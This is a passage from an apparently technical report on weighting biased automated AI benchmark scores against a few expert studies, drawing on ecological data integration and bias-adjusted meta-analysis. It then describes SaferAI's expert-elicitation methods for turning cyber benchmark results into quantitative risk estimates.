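| Volunteers, adjusted for the area of the site | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Volunteers, adjusted for total sightings at the site | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Both, in the joint model | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Both, with the professional survey cut by about 94% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The joint model did best for species in the professional survey, and it did almost as well when Giraud and colleagues kept only one listening point per site from a single year of that survey. Estimates from the reduced survey alone had a correlation of only 0.06 with the reference survey. For species that only the volunteers recorded, dividing by the total number of sightings worked about as well as the joint model. Random errors in the reference survey lower all the correlations. The test compared places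 rather than years, so it is weaker evidence about trends.

*Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and Hastie, 2014) applies the same idea to 36 eucalypt species in southeastern Australia, where collectors' records clustered near the coast and Sydney. The method assumes that this bias was the same for every species, so it can correct the estimated range of a species that no planned survey covered.

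The assumption can fail when observers look for particular things. Coron and colleagues give the example of birdwatchers who are mainly interested in waterbirds and seek out the few wet places within a site, which makes waterbirds seem far more common there than they are. In their simulations, the estimates were biased when the model left out such preferences and close to the true values when it included them.

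### Prairie-chickens counted from the air and the ground

*Melding Wildlife Surveys to Improve Conservation Inference* (Van Ee, Hagen and colleagues, 2022) is a closer parallel to estimating a trend in AI risk. It combines two surveys of the lesser prairie-chicken, a threatened grassland bird, in Kansas. Since 2012, helicopter crews have searched randomly chosen blocks of land every year except 2019. The flights are expensive and find few birds for the area they cover. State staff also count birds along 21 routes on the ground, but they placed these routes in good habitat, so the counts may not represent the whole range.

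Each survey has its own model of error. For the flights, the chance of spotting a group of birds depends on the group's size and its distance from the helicopter. For the ground counts, each male has some chance of being absent from its display site when the counter arrives. Both models estimate density, the number of birds per unit of area. A third model links these estimates through a hidden density that depends on the previous year's density, the habitat and the density in nearby places.

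Van Ee and colleagues fitted the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo in two stages. They first generated possible densities from each survey separately, then favoured those that agreed with the trend across both. Each stage took about two hours.

The combined estimates stayed close to those from the flights but were less uncertain and changed more smoothly. Between 2015 and 2016, density fell in the flight data but rose along the ground routes, and the combined estimate for 2016 was higher than the flight-only estimate. The model also estimated densities for 2005 to 2011 and for 2019, when there were no flights, and its estimates were more uncertain for the years before the flights began.

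The true number of birds is unknown, so Van Ee and colleagues also fitted the model to 1,200 simulated datasets. The combined estimates had smaller errors than those from the simulated flights alone, and their intervals contained the true density about as often. This held even when the ground routes were in the places with the highest expected density. The test was favourable because the simulated data came from the same density model that the researchers fitted, including the habitat variables that determined where the biased routes lay.

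Another set of simulations tested flights in two years out of three, every second year and every third year. Errors for individual places rose substantially in the years without flights. Estimates for the whole range were usually about as good as with annual flights, but occasionally they were very poor, more often as flights became rarer. The species' population is prone to sharp rises and falls. In 2013, after two years of extreme drought, the estimated Kansas population fell by 14%, and Van Ee and colleagues say the size of the fall would have been difficult to measure without flights.

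### When biased data make an estimate worse

Combining datasets is now common enough in ecology that official guidance covers it. JNCC, a public body that advises on nature conservation in Britain, lists greater precision and better correction of bias among the advantages in its *Introduction to model-based data integration*. In *Integrated distribution modeling resolves asynchrony between bat population impacts and occupancy trends*, combining several methods of monitoring bats made the intervals for average abundance 31% to 46% narrower than those from mobile sound recordings alone. The narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the true value, which nobody knows for wild bats.

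If the model leaves out the bias, a large dataset can overwhelm a small one. In the earlier example, 10,000 automated results gave 30% and 100 expert judgements gave the true rate of 20%. A joint model without a bias term would estimate 29.9%, with a standard error of only 0.5 points. Describing the bias incorrectly, such as modelling it as linear drift when it jumped, can have a similar effect.

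Ecologists' simulations differ on how much good data a combined model needs. *Integration of mark–recapture and acoustic detections for unbiased population estimation* cites one simulation in which combining the datasets beat using the unbiased survey alone only above a certain sample size, and another in which sample size made little difference. *Improving national-scale breeding bird surveys with integrated distance sampling* found narrower intervals with combined data in all its simulated designs, but warns that results can be biased if the datasets cover different periods or regions and the model does not account for the difference. AI evaluators could run into this problem if the automated scores came from a newer version of a model than the one the experts tested.

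It would help to know whether two datasets are compatible before combining them. Goldstein, Doser and Pease tested for compatibility in simulated data, both before and after fitting joint models. The tests could not usefully distinguish cases where combining the data improved the results from cases where it made them worse.

Linking the datasets more loosely may be safer. In a correlation model, each dataset has its own trend, and the analyst estimates how closely the trends move together. In a covariate model, the analyst uses the biased data only to predict the better data. In *Integrating multiple data sources in species distribution modeling*, Pacifici, Reich and colleagues (2017) found that a fully shared trend worked best when the second dataset was good, and that the two looser links worked better when it was poor. Suhaimi and Blair also report that correlation models gave good estimates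 even when the causes of the bias were unknown. Using the biased data only to set a prior distribution improved little on using the good data alone. *Incorporating Data Sets With Multiple Sources of Uncertainty* recommends filtering less reliable data strictly and using them as predictors.

A covariate model for AI would predict expert results from automated scores. If the scores were useless, their estimated effect would be close to zero, much as λ falls to zero in PPI++. But fitting a straight line means estimating a slope and an intercept, so three expert studies leave only one degree of freedom for judging the fit. Looser links between scores and expert results depend less on assumptions about the bias, but they need more expert studies.

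### What carries over to AI

The basic structure carries over to AI evaluation, and AI researchers already use some of its parts. The regression that AISI researchers proposed for grader effects could supply the observer terms, and the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks could combine many automated scores into one series. Unlike ecologists, who cannot go back to 2013 and count the birds again, AI evaluators can still have experts assess an old model's stored outputs. The experts can also label the same outputs that the automated grader marked, which measures the grader's bias more precisely than two separate samples would.

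Giraud and colleagues had data on 34 species at 63 sites, and Van Ee and colleagues had 17 years of counts, but METR's maintainers reviewed code from only five AI models. Five results give four changes in bias, each with a large random error. That is far too few to estimate how much the bias usually drifts, so the analyst has to assume a value for the drift and show how the trend changes with other values.

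One way to get more from a few expert studies is to treat areas of capability the way Giraud and colleagues treat species. If the bias in hacking, chemistry and biology scores changed by the same amount over time, expert studies in one or two areas could correct the trend in all of them, even if the areas started with different biases. METR's results give some reason to doubt the assumption of equal changes, because the gap between the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance rate appeared to widen for Sphinx and narrow for scikit-learn. The two trends differ by 2.7 standard errors, although this is the largest of three possible comparisons and is in percentage points, not log-odds. The assumption would also fail if questions leaked in only one subject.

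AI capabilities can change abruptly from one release to the next, so a model that assumes mostly small random changes may describe them poorly. An analyst can measure time in releases instead of quarters, or use a distribution that allows occasional large jumps. Either option widens the uncertainty interval after a new release until experts have tested the new model. The prairie-chicken simulations suggest that infrequent expert studies will usually be adequate when the trend is smooth but will sometimes fail badly when it changes suddenly.

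AI systems from one developer are not independent either, because they share training data and methods. Like similar graders, several of them may provide little more information about bias in general than one or two unrelated systems would. Van Ee and colleagues allowed nearby places to have similar densities, and a statistical model of AI risk could allow related systems to have similar biases.

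A new training method may also raise both a system's true rate and the automated score's bias. The equations above treat w(t) and v(t) as independent, so they would give intervals that are too narrow just after such a change. Analysts can add a correlation between w(t) and v(t), but to estimate it they need expert studies from before and after several such changes.

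## How much weight each source should receive

A joint model has to weight the automated scores against the few expert studies. The usual rule is to weight each source by one over its variance. This works only if the variance includes all the important errors. Automated scores have little sampling error but may have a large bias, so the rule can give them too much weight relative to the expert studies.

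### Weighting by variance

Medical researchers use this rule to combine trials. If the studies measure the same quantity and differ only through sampling error, as Villner and Bottai (2025) explain in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, the appropriate average is

pooled estimate = Σ(w × estimate) / Σw, with w = 1/s²,

where s is a study's standard error. The standard error of the average is 1/√Σw.

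In an invented example, automated scores show growth of 0.40 log-odds a quarter, with a standard error of 0.02. Two expert studies eight quarters apart show growth of 0.20 log-odds a quarter, with a standard error of 0.053. Weighting each source by one over its squared standard error gives weights of 2,500 and 356, so the automated scores get 88% of the total weight. The pooled growth is 0.375, with a standard error of 0.019. If the true rate began at 20%, the pooled growth would take it to 83% in two years, while the experts' figure would take it to 55%. The two sources differ by 3.5 standard errors, which sampling error alone would almost never produce.

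Now suppose that the bias of the automated scores may drift by a steady amount each quarter, and that the analyst's prior for this amount is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance of the automated estimate of growth becomes

0.02² + 0.15² = 0.0229,

and its weight falls from 2,500 to 44. The automated scores now get 11% of the total weight. The pooled growth is 0.22 with a standard error of 0.05, which would take the true rate from 20% to about 60%.

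More automated data cannot reduce the 0.15. A hundred times as many automated results would cut the sampling error from 0.02 to 0.002, but would raise the automated scores' share of the weight only from 10.9% to 11.1%. Four times as many expert labels would nearly halve the standard error of the pooled growth estimate, to 0.026.

A random-effects model, the standard choice when studies disagree, does not solve the problem. It adds the same variance, η², to every study, so that w = 1/(s² + η²). In the example, a common method of estimating η gives 0.136, so the automated scores get 53% of the weight and the pooled growth is 0.31 with a standard error of 0.10. The interval is suitably wide, but its centre is roughly halfway between the two sources' estimates because the model assumes both are equally likely to be wrong. *Use of a random effects meta‐analysis in the design and analysis* makes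 the same objection for clinical trials, noting that if flaws in past trials have biased their results, the random-effects average is biased too.

### Large samples and confident error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √[(N − n)/n] × σ.

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of answers across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include that person. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero.

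Survey data from the 2016 US presidential election suggest that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. Meng calculates that with this ρ, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. If true support were 50%, the estimate would be off by about 2.5 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin of error would be less than 0.1 points.

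Meng's formula assumes that the recorded answers are correct, so in AI evaluation it applies to the choice of tasks, not to mistakes in marking. If benchmarks favour tasks that software can grade, and AI systems do better on those tasks than on others, ρ is positive. Benchmark results alone are not enough to estimate the size of ρ because they contain no data on the tasks left out.

Weighting sources by sample size can give almost all the weight to the least accurate ones. Among the vaccination surveys that Bradley and colleagues studied, the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high in mid-May 2021, a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high, and the panel of about 1,000 people was 4.2 points too high. Weighting the three by sample size would have given the panel 0.3% of the weight and produced an average about 16 points too high.

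Bradley and colleagues also found that the Census survey, like the Facebook one, exaggerated the rate of increase. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) responds to an earlier version of their paper. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, argue that its purpose was to detect changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias changes slowly. In late March 2021, the survey ranked states by vaccination rate about as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have, and by summer, about as well as a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000.

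*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* supports part of this defence. The Facebook survey typically estimated the level of vaccination in the United States only as accurately as a random sample of 15 people would, but it estimated the change from one week to the next as accurately as a random sample of about 10,000.

These findings are compatible because small weekly errors add up. The median error in the weekly change was 0.7 percentage points, which would come to nearly 10 points over the 14 weeks compared. The survey was therefore useful for following vaccination from week to week but unreliable for measuring the rise over several months.

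The weight automated AI scores should receive also depends on the time between the expert studies. In the worked example, the studies are eight quarters apart, and the automated scores get 11% of the weight. If the same two studies were only one quarter apart, they would measure quarterly growth much less precisely, and the automated scores would get 89%.

### Putting a prior on the bias

The worked example limits the influence of the automated scores with an explicit prior on their drift. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, the analyst subtracts m from the automated estimate and gives it the weight

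w = 1/(s² + τ²).

A prior centred on an upward drift of 0.10 a quarter would lower the automated estimate from 0.40 to 0.30 and the pooled growth estimate from 0.22 to 0.21. The method fails if τ is too small or m is badly wrong.

Past comparisons can suggest reasonable values. In METR's study of code reviews, the automated score rose faster than the maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rate. Converted to log-odds at their average levels, the two rates of increase differ by roughly 0.1 a quarter. This is only one study of five models, but it suggests that a standard deviation of 0.15 is not excessive. Meng similarly proposes using the values of ρ for individual states in 2016 to form a prior for the 2020 election.

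#### Bias-adjusted meta-analysis

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, extend the approach to many studies, each with several biases. They first define the target question and describe an ideal version of each study. Internal bias is the difference between the actual study and its ideal version. External bias is the difference between what the ideal version would measure and the target question. For a hacking benchmark, leaked questions would cause internal bias, and test networks simpler than real ones would cause external bias.

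Reviewers then complete a checklist for each study and mark a likely range for each bias. The pooled estimate is

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τᵢ² + η²),

where yᵢ is the result of study i, mᵢ is the sum of the expected biases and τᵢ² is the sum of their variances. The term η² allows for any remaining disagreement between studies.

Turner and colleagues applied the method to a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Only one of the eight comparative studies was a randomised trial. An official appraisal had based its main conclusions on the two most relevant studies, but the method let Turner and colleagues use all eight. The adjustment moved the combined estimate about 10% further from no effect and almost tripled its variance, which made the interval about 1.7 times as wide.

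Adding the variances assumes that the biases are independent. If three biases each have a standard deviation of 0.087, the standard deviation of their total is 0.15 if they are independent and 0.26 if they always move together. Biases can also be correlated across sources. Suppose that nine benchmarks all show growth of 0.40, each with the drift prior from the example. If the analyst treats their drifts as independent, the benchmarks together get 52% of the weight and raise the pooled growth to 0.30. If one cause, such as a new training method, makes them all drift together, they should get only the 11% that a single benchmark would get.

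The formula also assumes that each bias adds a fixed amount. Turner and colleagues separately treat biases that grow with the effect, such as the bias from studying the wrong dose of a drug. If measured progress on an AI test is always twice the real progress, the bias shrinks when progress slows, and subtracting a fixed amount would then overcorrect.

#### Learning the bias from earlier studies

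Welton and colleagues developed a version that relies less on reviewers' opinions. It treats trials at low risk of bias as measuring the true effect δᵢ, and trials at high risk as measuring

δᵢ + βᵢ, where βᵢ has mean b and variance κ².

Collections of earlier meta-analyses show how the results of the two kinds of trial usually differ, and so provide priors for b and κ. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* instead gives each trial's bias its own prior mean and variance. The approach assumes that the biases in new trials resemble those in earlier ones. AI researchers have too few paired automated and expert results to estimate b and κ well, and the biases of old benchmarks may not resemble those of new ones.

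### Discounting the automated data

Ibrahim and Chen's power prior reduces a source's influence without describing its bias. The analyst raises the likelihood of the automated data to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of expert data × (likelihood of automated data)^a.

The automated data count in full when a is 1 and not at all when a is 0. For normally distributed errors, their weight becomes a/s². In the example, an apparently cautious choice of a = 0.5 would still give the automated scores 78% of the weight. To reduce their share to 11%, a would have to be about 0.017.

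Even with that power, the automated results' share of the weight would rise to about 92% if there were a hundred times as many of them, whereas the prior on drift would keep it at 11%. The power prior suits a source that measures the right quantity but deserves less confidence than its size suggests. It does not correct for drift in a known direction. Analysts can estimate the power, a, from the data, much as prediction-powered inference chooses λ from expert labels, but here they have only one pair of growth rates to estimate it from.

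Commensurate priors, which Hobbs and colleagues developed, let the amount of borrowing depend on how well the sources agree. For a trend, the model is

true growth = automated growth + a difference with mean 0 and standard deviation τ,

where τ is unknown and has its own prior. Close agreement makes small values of τ more plausible and increases the weight of the automated scores. Suppose that τ is either 0.02 or 0.30, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that the standard errors are the same as before. If the experts find growth of 0.20, the results are:

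| Growth in automated scores | Weight on automated scores | Pooled growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 65% | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 46% | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 5% | 0.21 |

The method handles a large conflict well because it gives the automated scores almost no weight. A moderate conflict causes a larger error. A gap of 0.10 is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be chance, and the automated scores keep nearly half the weight. If the gap is due to drift, the pooled estimate is further from the truth than when the drift is twice as large. The method also needs expert results for comparison. A source whose scores matched the experts' results in the past keeps its high weight after the last expert study, even if it has since begun to drift.

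### Restricting feedback between sources

In a joint model, data from one source can change estimates that an analyst meant to take from another. Consider the earlier grader, whose sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80% were both estimated from 100 expert labels. It passed 42% of the old model's unlabelled outputs, which gave a Rogan–Gladen estimate of 31%. Suppose it now passes only 15% of 10,000 outputs from a new model. If its specificity were 80%, it should pass at least 20%.

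A joint model that assumes the same error rates for both AI models would therefore raise the specificity to at least 85%. At 85%, the estimate for the old model rises from 31% to 36%. This change is justified if the grader is equally specific on both models. If its specificity is higher only on the new model, because of that model's writing style, the new data have made a sound estimate of the old model worse.

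A cut model prevents this. Write φ for the grader's error rates, Z for the expert labels, θ for the true rates and Y for the automated scores. The full joint model uses

p(φ | Z, Y) × p(θ | φ, Y),

and the cut model replaces it with

p(φ | Z) × p(θ | φ, Y).

The analyst draws a sensitivity and a specificity that are plausible given the expert labels alone, holds them fixed while estimating the true rates from the automated scores, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results therefore includes the uncertainty in the calibration. In the example, many draws would put the new model's true rate at zero, a sign that the old calibration does not fit the new model.

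The prairie-chicken analysis by Van Ee and colleagues also had two stages, but it was not a cut model because the second stage revised the density estimates from the first. Cutting the feedback wastes information when both sources are sound. The cut model's result is not the posterior distribution of any single model, so its intervals may be too narrow or too wide. Simple ways of programming the cut can give the wrong distribution, so analysts often run a separate calculation for each draw from the first stage.

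The strictest way to reduce the automated scores' weight in the trend estimate would be to take the amount of growth only from the experts and use the automated scores only to estimate when that growth happened. In the worked example, this would raise the standard error only slightly, from 0.050 to 0.053.

### The dispute over expert judgements of quality

The data are often not enough to determine how biased a source is, so someone has to judge it. One simple approach is to score each study's quality and use the score as its weight. Experts can help because they know things that are not in the data. For example, they may know that a benchmark's questions have appeared online, or that the testers had access to a model for only two days.

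Public-health researchers have used such judgements. For *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, a study on stockpiling influenza drugs for a pandemic, five reviewers independently estimated the biases in an observational hospital study that none of them had worked on. The researchers then corrected the hospital study's results using the median of the reviewers' estimates.

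Turner and colleagues nevertheless consider weighting by quality scores inadequate. Many items on a quality checklist may be unrelated to bias, and a score does not indicate the direction of bias. A low score reduces a study's weight but does not correct its result. Standard checklists have a similar limit. According to *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis*, they sort studies into categories such as low or high risk of bias, which is only a first step towards correcting the results.

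Opinions about bias can also be wrong. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* used a statistical model to pick the most and least biased trials in each of a selection of meta-analyses, drawn from a database of 228 in medicine. It then compared the model's picks with opinions on which of the two trials was more biased. Agreement was only moderate, but the model's estimates contain errors too, so this does not show whether the model or the opinions were more often right.

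A more serious objection is that a judgement about quality can hide a preference for a particular answer. Suppose regulators in the worked example would act if growth exceeded 0.30 a quarter. The probability that it does is about 48% if the standard deviation for drift is set at 0.05, but about 6% if it is set at 0.15. An analyst who had already seen both results could choose the value that led to the decision they preferred and defend it as expert judgement.

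Defenders of the method reply that analysts can publish their priors before seeing the results, and that critics can then repeat the calculation with their own. Leaving out the bias is also a judgement, since it assumes that the drift is zero. This reply is convincing for a prior on drift, because a standard deviation of 0.15 implies how far automated and expert results should differ, which later studies can check. It is weaker for a quality score, because a score of 0.2 implies nothing about the size of the bias, so no later result could show it to be wrong.

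### Testing the weights

The most direct test is to withhold an expert study, fit the model to all the other data and predict what the study found. The prediction has to include the study's sampling error. The analyst repeats this for every expert study and counts how often the 95% prediction intervals contain the result. Withholding the latest study is the hardest test, because the model has to extrapolate as it would for a new AI system.

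In the worked example, suppose the first expert study found a true rate of 20% and the analyst withholds the second study, which found 55%, from the model. If the model leaves out drift, its 95% interval for the second result is 72% to 94%, which excludes the 55% result. If the standard deviation of the drift is 0.15, the interval is 33% to 99%, which includes it.

An interval that wide would contain almost any result, so as well as checking coverage, the analyst should compare the probability density each model assigned to the actual result, which penalises needlessly wide intervals. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the density is about 80 times as high as with no drift, but only 8% higher than with 0.30. A single withheld study can therefore rule out the assumption of no drift, but is not enough to show how much drift to allow for.

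Coverage is also hard to measure with few studies. If all five intervals in a set of five contain the result, the true coverage could still be as low as 55%. The small vaccination panel's record of 10 out of 11 is consistent with true coverage anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. Showing with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% would take 59 expert studies without a miss.

Simulations can supplement these tests. The analyst generates data with a known growth and drift, fits the model, and checks whether its intervals contain the known growth. The next table gives results for the worked example. The last column shows how often a 95% interval would contain the true growth if the automated scores really drifted by 0.20 a quarter.

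| Assumed standard deviation of drift | Weight on automated scores | Pooled growth (standard error) | Gap between sources, in standard errors | Coverage if drift is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.375 (0.019) | 3.5 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 0.30 (0.038) | 2.6 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 21% | 0.24 (0.047) | 1.7 | 88% |
| 0.15 | 11% | 0.22 (0.050) | 1.2 | 94% |
| 0.30 | 3% | 0.21 (0.052) | 0.7 | 95% |

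Allowing for too little drift is much worse than allowing for too much. If there is no drift, assuming a drift of 0.15 makes the interval about 2.7 times wider than necessary. If the drift is 0.20, assuming none produces an interval that almost never contains the true value.

A report on the trend should include results for the whole range of assumptions. Jackson and colleagues note that if a risk model's output barely changes when one input varies widely, an error in that input matters less. Here, pooled growth falls only from 0.24 to 0.21 as the assumed drift rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Pooled growth is much higher when the assumed drift is close to zero, but if the experts' results are sound, the gap between the sources makes such a small drift implausible.

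The experts' standards can also drift, and a withheld expert study will not reveal this if all the experts changed in the same way. The sensitivity analysis should include a prior on expert drift. With prior standard deviations of 0.05 for drift in the experts' standards and 0.15 for drift in the automated scores, the automated scores' share of the weight rises from 11% to 19%, and the pooled growth becomes 0.24 with a standard error of 0.066.

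## From measured capability to estimated risk

Even a good estimate of the trend in capability leaves out attackers, defences and safeguards, so risk can fall while capability rises. In an invented example, criminal groups produce working malware 25% of the time without AI and 45% of the time with an AI system's full help. If 80% of the groups can get round the safeguards, the average success rate is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 25, or 41%. The next system raises the success rate with full help to 60%, but only 30% of groups can get round its safeguards, so the average falls to 35.5%. AISI's timed attacks on two systems' safeguards showed that access to full help can change quickly.

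### From a benchmark task to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to measure one link between capability and harm. In their scenario, a cybercrime group tricks its way into a large company's network by email, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. Cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that the malware step succeeds, assuming the emails had worked and the group had full use of an AI system. As a starting point, the researchers gave them professional forecasters' estimate of 25% without AI.

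The researchers measured capability with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. AI models that fail puzzles with short solve times rarely solve those with longer ones, so a single puzzle can represent a level of capability. The researchers picked five puzzles, with solve times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, they asked how likely the group was to succeed if that puzzle was the hardest the AI system could solve.

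The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven completed the two-hour online workshop. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to make an estimate alone, discuss it and revise it. This procedure, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), does not require the experts to agree. The researchers then excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The table shows the averages of the revised estimates from the five experts with published answers for every puzzle.

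| First solve time of the hardest puzzle solved | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Group A reasoned that an AI system that solves hard puzzles would greatly help the many criminal groups that lack technical skill. Group B disagreed because it thought that isolated puzzles do not test the many connected problems in real malware work, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

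For the hardest puzzle, answers differed by at most 5 points within a group, but the groups' averages were 34 points apart. Discussion may have produced some of the agreement within groups, since one member of Group B wrote that it had changed how they judged the puzzle. The average of the five answers would have a standard error of about 8 points if they were independent, but if each group in effect gave only one opinion, the midpoint between the groups would have a standard error of about 17 points.

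Murray and colleagues estimated probabilities between the five puzzles by fitting a curve with Bayesian interpolation, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The curve gives less weight to puzzles on which the experts disagreed more, so it is least certain for the hardest puzzles, which matter most for future systems. The researchers present the curve as an illustration of the general relationship, not as a source of exact probabilities.

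Solve time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Group A's average estimate fell slightly between the second and third puzzles, and one member explained that the third was more tedious than creative. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates each time, because they saw the puzzles in order of solve time.

Any error in measuring capability carries over into the probability. If a system can solve the 244-minute puzzle but poor prompting makes it appear unable to solve anything harder than the 123-minute one, the average estimate falls from 48% to 35%.

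### SaferAI's method, step by step

The malware study covered one step of one attack. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at the same organisation, SaferAI, published a six-step method for estimating the annual damage from whole scenarios.

1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, have been common in the past or are likely to change because of AI.
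2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each necessary step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Incident records and case studies supply figures for a world without useful AI, and a specialist reviews them. In one check, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three.
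4. **Choose indicators.** Each quantity gets the benchmark most relevant to it. The best systems must still score well below the maximum. The researchers also exclude benchmarks that use an AI grader, because the grader could change.
5. **Ask experts how AI changes each quantity.** They answer for about five levels of benchmark performance. At each level they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
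6. **Simulate the total.** A computer draws a possible value for every quantity, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times to obtain a distribution.

For the simulation, the analysts turn each expert's answers about a probability into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only values between 0 and 1. For numbers of attacks or amounts of damage they use a related curve, the PERT distribution. Its mean is

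(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

Each draw takes all its values from one expert, and every expert is equally likely to be chosen. If half the experts expect little damage and half expect a great deal, the final distribution includes both views.

Murray and colleagues use only benchmarks as indicators. Red-teaming and uplift studies could also serve as indicators, but their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. The experts therefore estimate how benchmark scores translate into risk, without testing the AI system themselves, and any bias in the scores carries over into the risk estimates.

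A three-step attack shows how the quantities multiply. All the numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success at each of the three steps | 50%, 40%, 50% | 60%, 50%, 60% |
| Success of the whole attack | 10% | 18% |
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 2.4 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $62 million |

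No step becomes more than 10 percentage points easier, but the whole attack succeeds 80% more often. Combined with 20% increases in each of the other three quantities, this roughly triples expected damage. Defences compound in the same way, so halving the attackers' success at the last step would halve the damage to $31 million. Errors also compound. If the true figures with AI were 55%, 45% and 55%, the damage would be $47 million, and the estimate of $62 million would be about a third too high.

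### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The indicators are two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws that an AI system has to find, exploit or repair.

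They compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best performance known in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was saturation, meaning a system that reliably solves every task in both. At both levels they assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so the results don't account for any protection safeguards might provide.

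Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each estimated ten quantities at five capability levels, making 50 sets of estimates, and then did a second round after discussion. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five specialists with different backgrounds and asked it to simulate each one's answers. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

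Estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the October 2025 level, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. Estimated risk was higher still at saturation. No single quantity explained the increases across all scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the models estimated that AI had lowered the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts expected the AI tools of the time to mislead or hinder attackers. Another, statistical reason was that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline's.

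Under the PERT formula, a narrower range can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 2 to 100, which gives a mean of 24. A simulated expert estimates that AI will raise the most likely number to 12, with a range of only 8 to 16. The mean is then 12, half the baseline. For the same reason, an estimated trend could fall just because later experts were more confident.

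#### Human and AI-simulated experts compared

On the one scenario that both assessed, the AI-simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of the other quantities were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. Multiplying the quantities enlarges these differences. If three quantities are each 50% lower, their product is 87.5% lower. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten.

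The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because one AI model wrote all the simulated answers. They sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable system, even though they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every capability level. Experts also did not consistently give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

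Agreement with people does not show that the simulated experts are right. In an earlier test based on the malware workshop, their estimates closely followed those of one of the two human groups, but those groups had disagreed widely with each other. Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted researchers to test simulated experts further because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, since an AI system would be estimating the danger of systems like itself, and recommend combining its estimates with human oversight.

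### Networks, uplift trials and measurement trees

SaferAI's scenarios are a simple kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Jackson and colleagues compare them with a second framework, which some of the same researchers proposed earlier in 2026. It uses a larger network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold for action, such as a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment. This network includes defences as a separate factor, so it can represent cases where better protection offsets a rise in capability.

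New evidence changes the estimate through Bayes' rule. Suppose the probability that a system has crossed the threshold starts at 20%, and a benchmark result is three times as likely if the system has crossed it than if it hasn't. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability rises to 43%. The network therefore weights each piece of evidence by how well it distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones. Someone still has to supply the conditional probabilities, and their number grows quickly. A yes-or-no quantity that depends on five other yes-or-no quantities needs 32 of them, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

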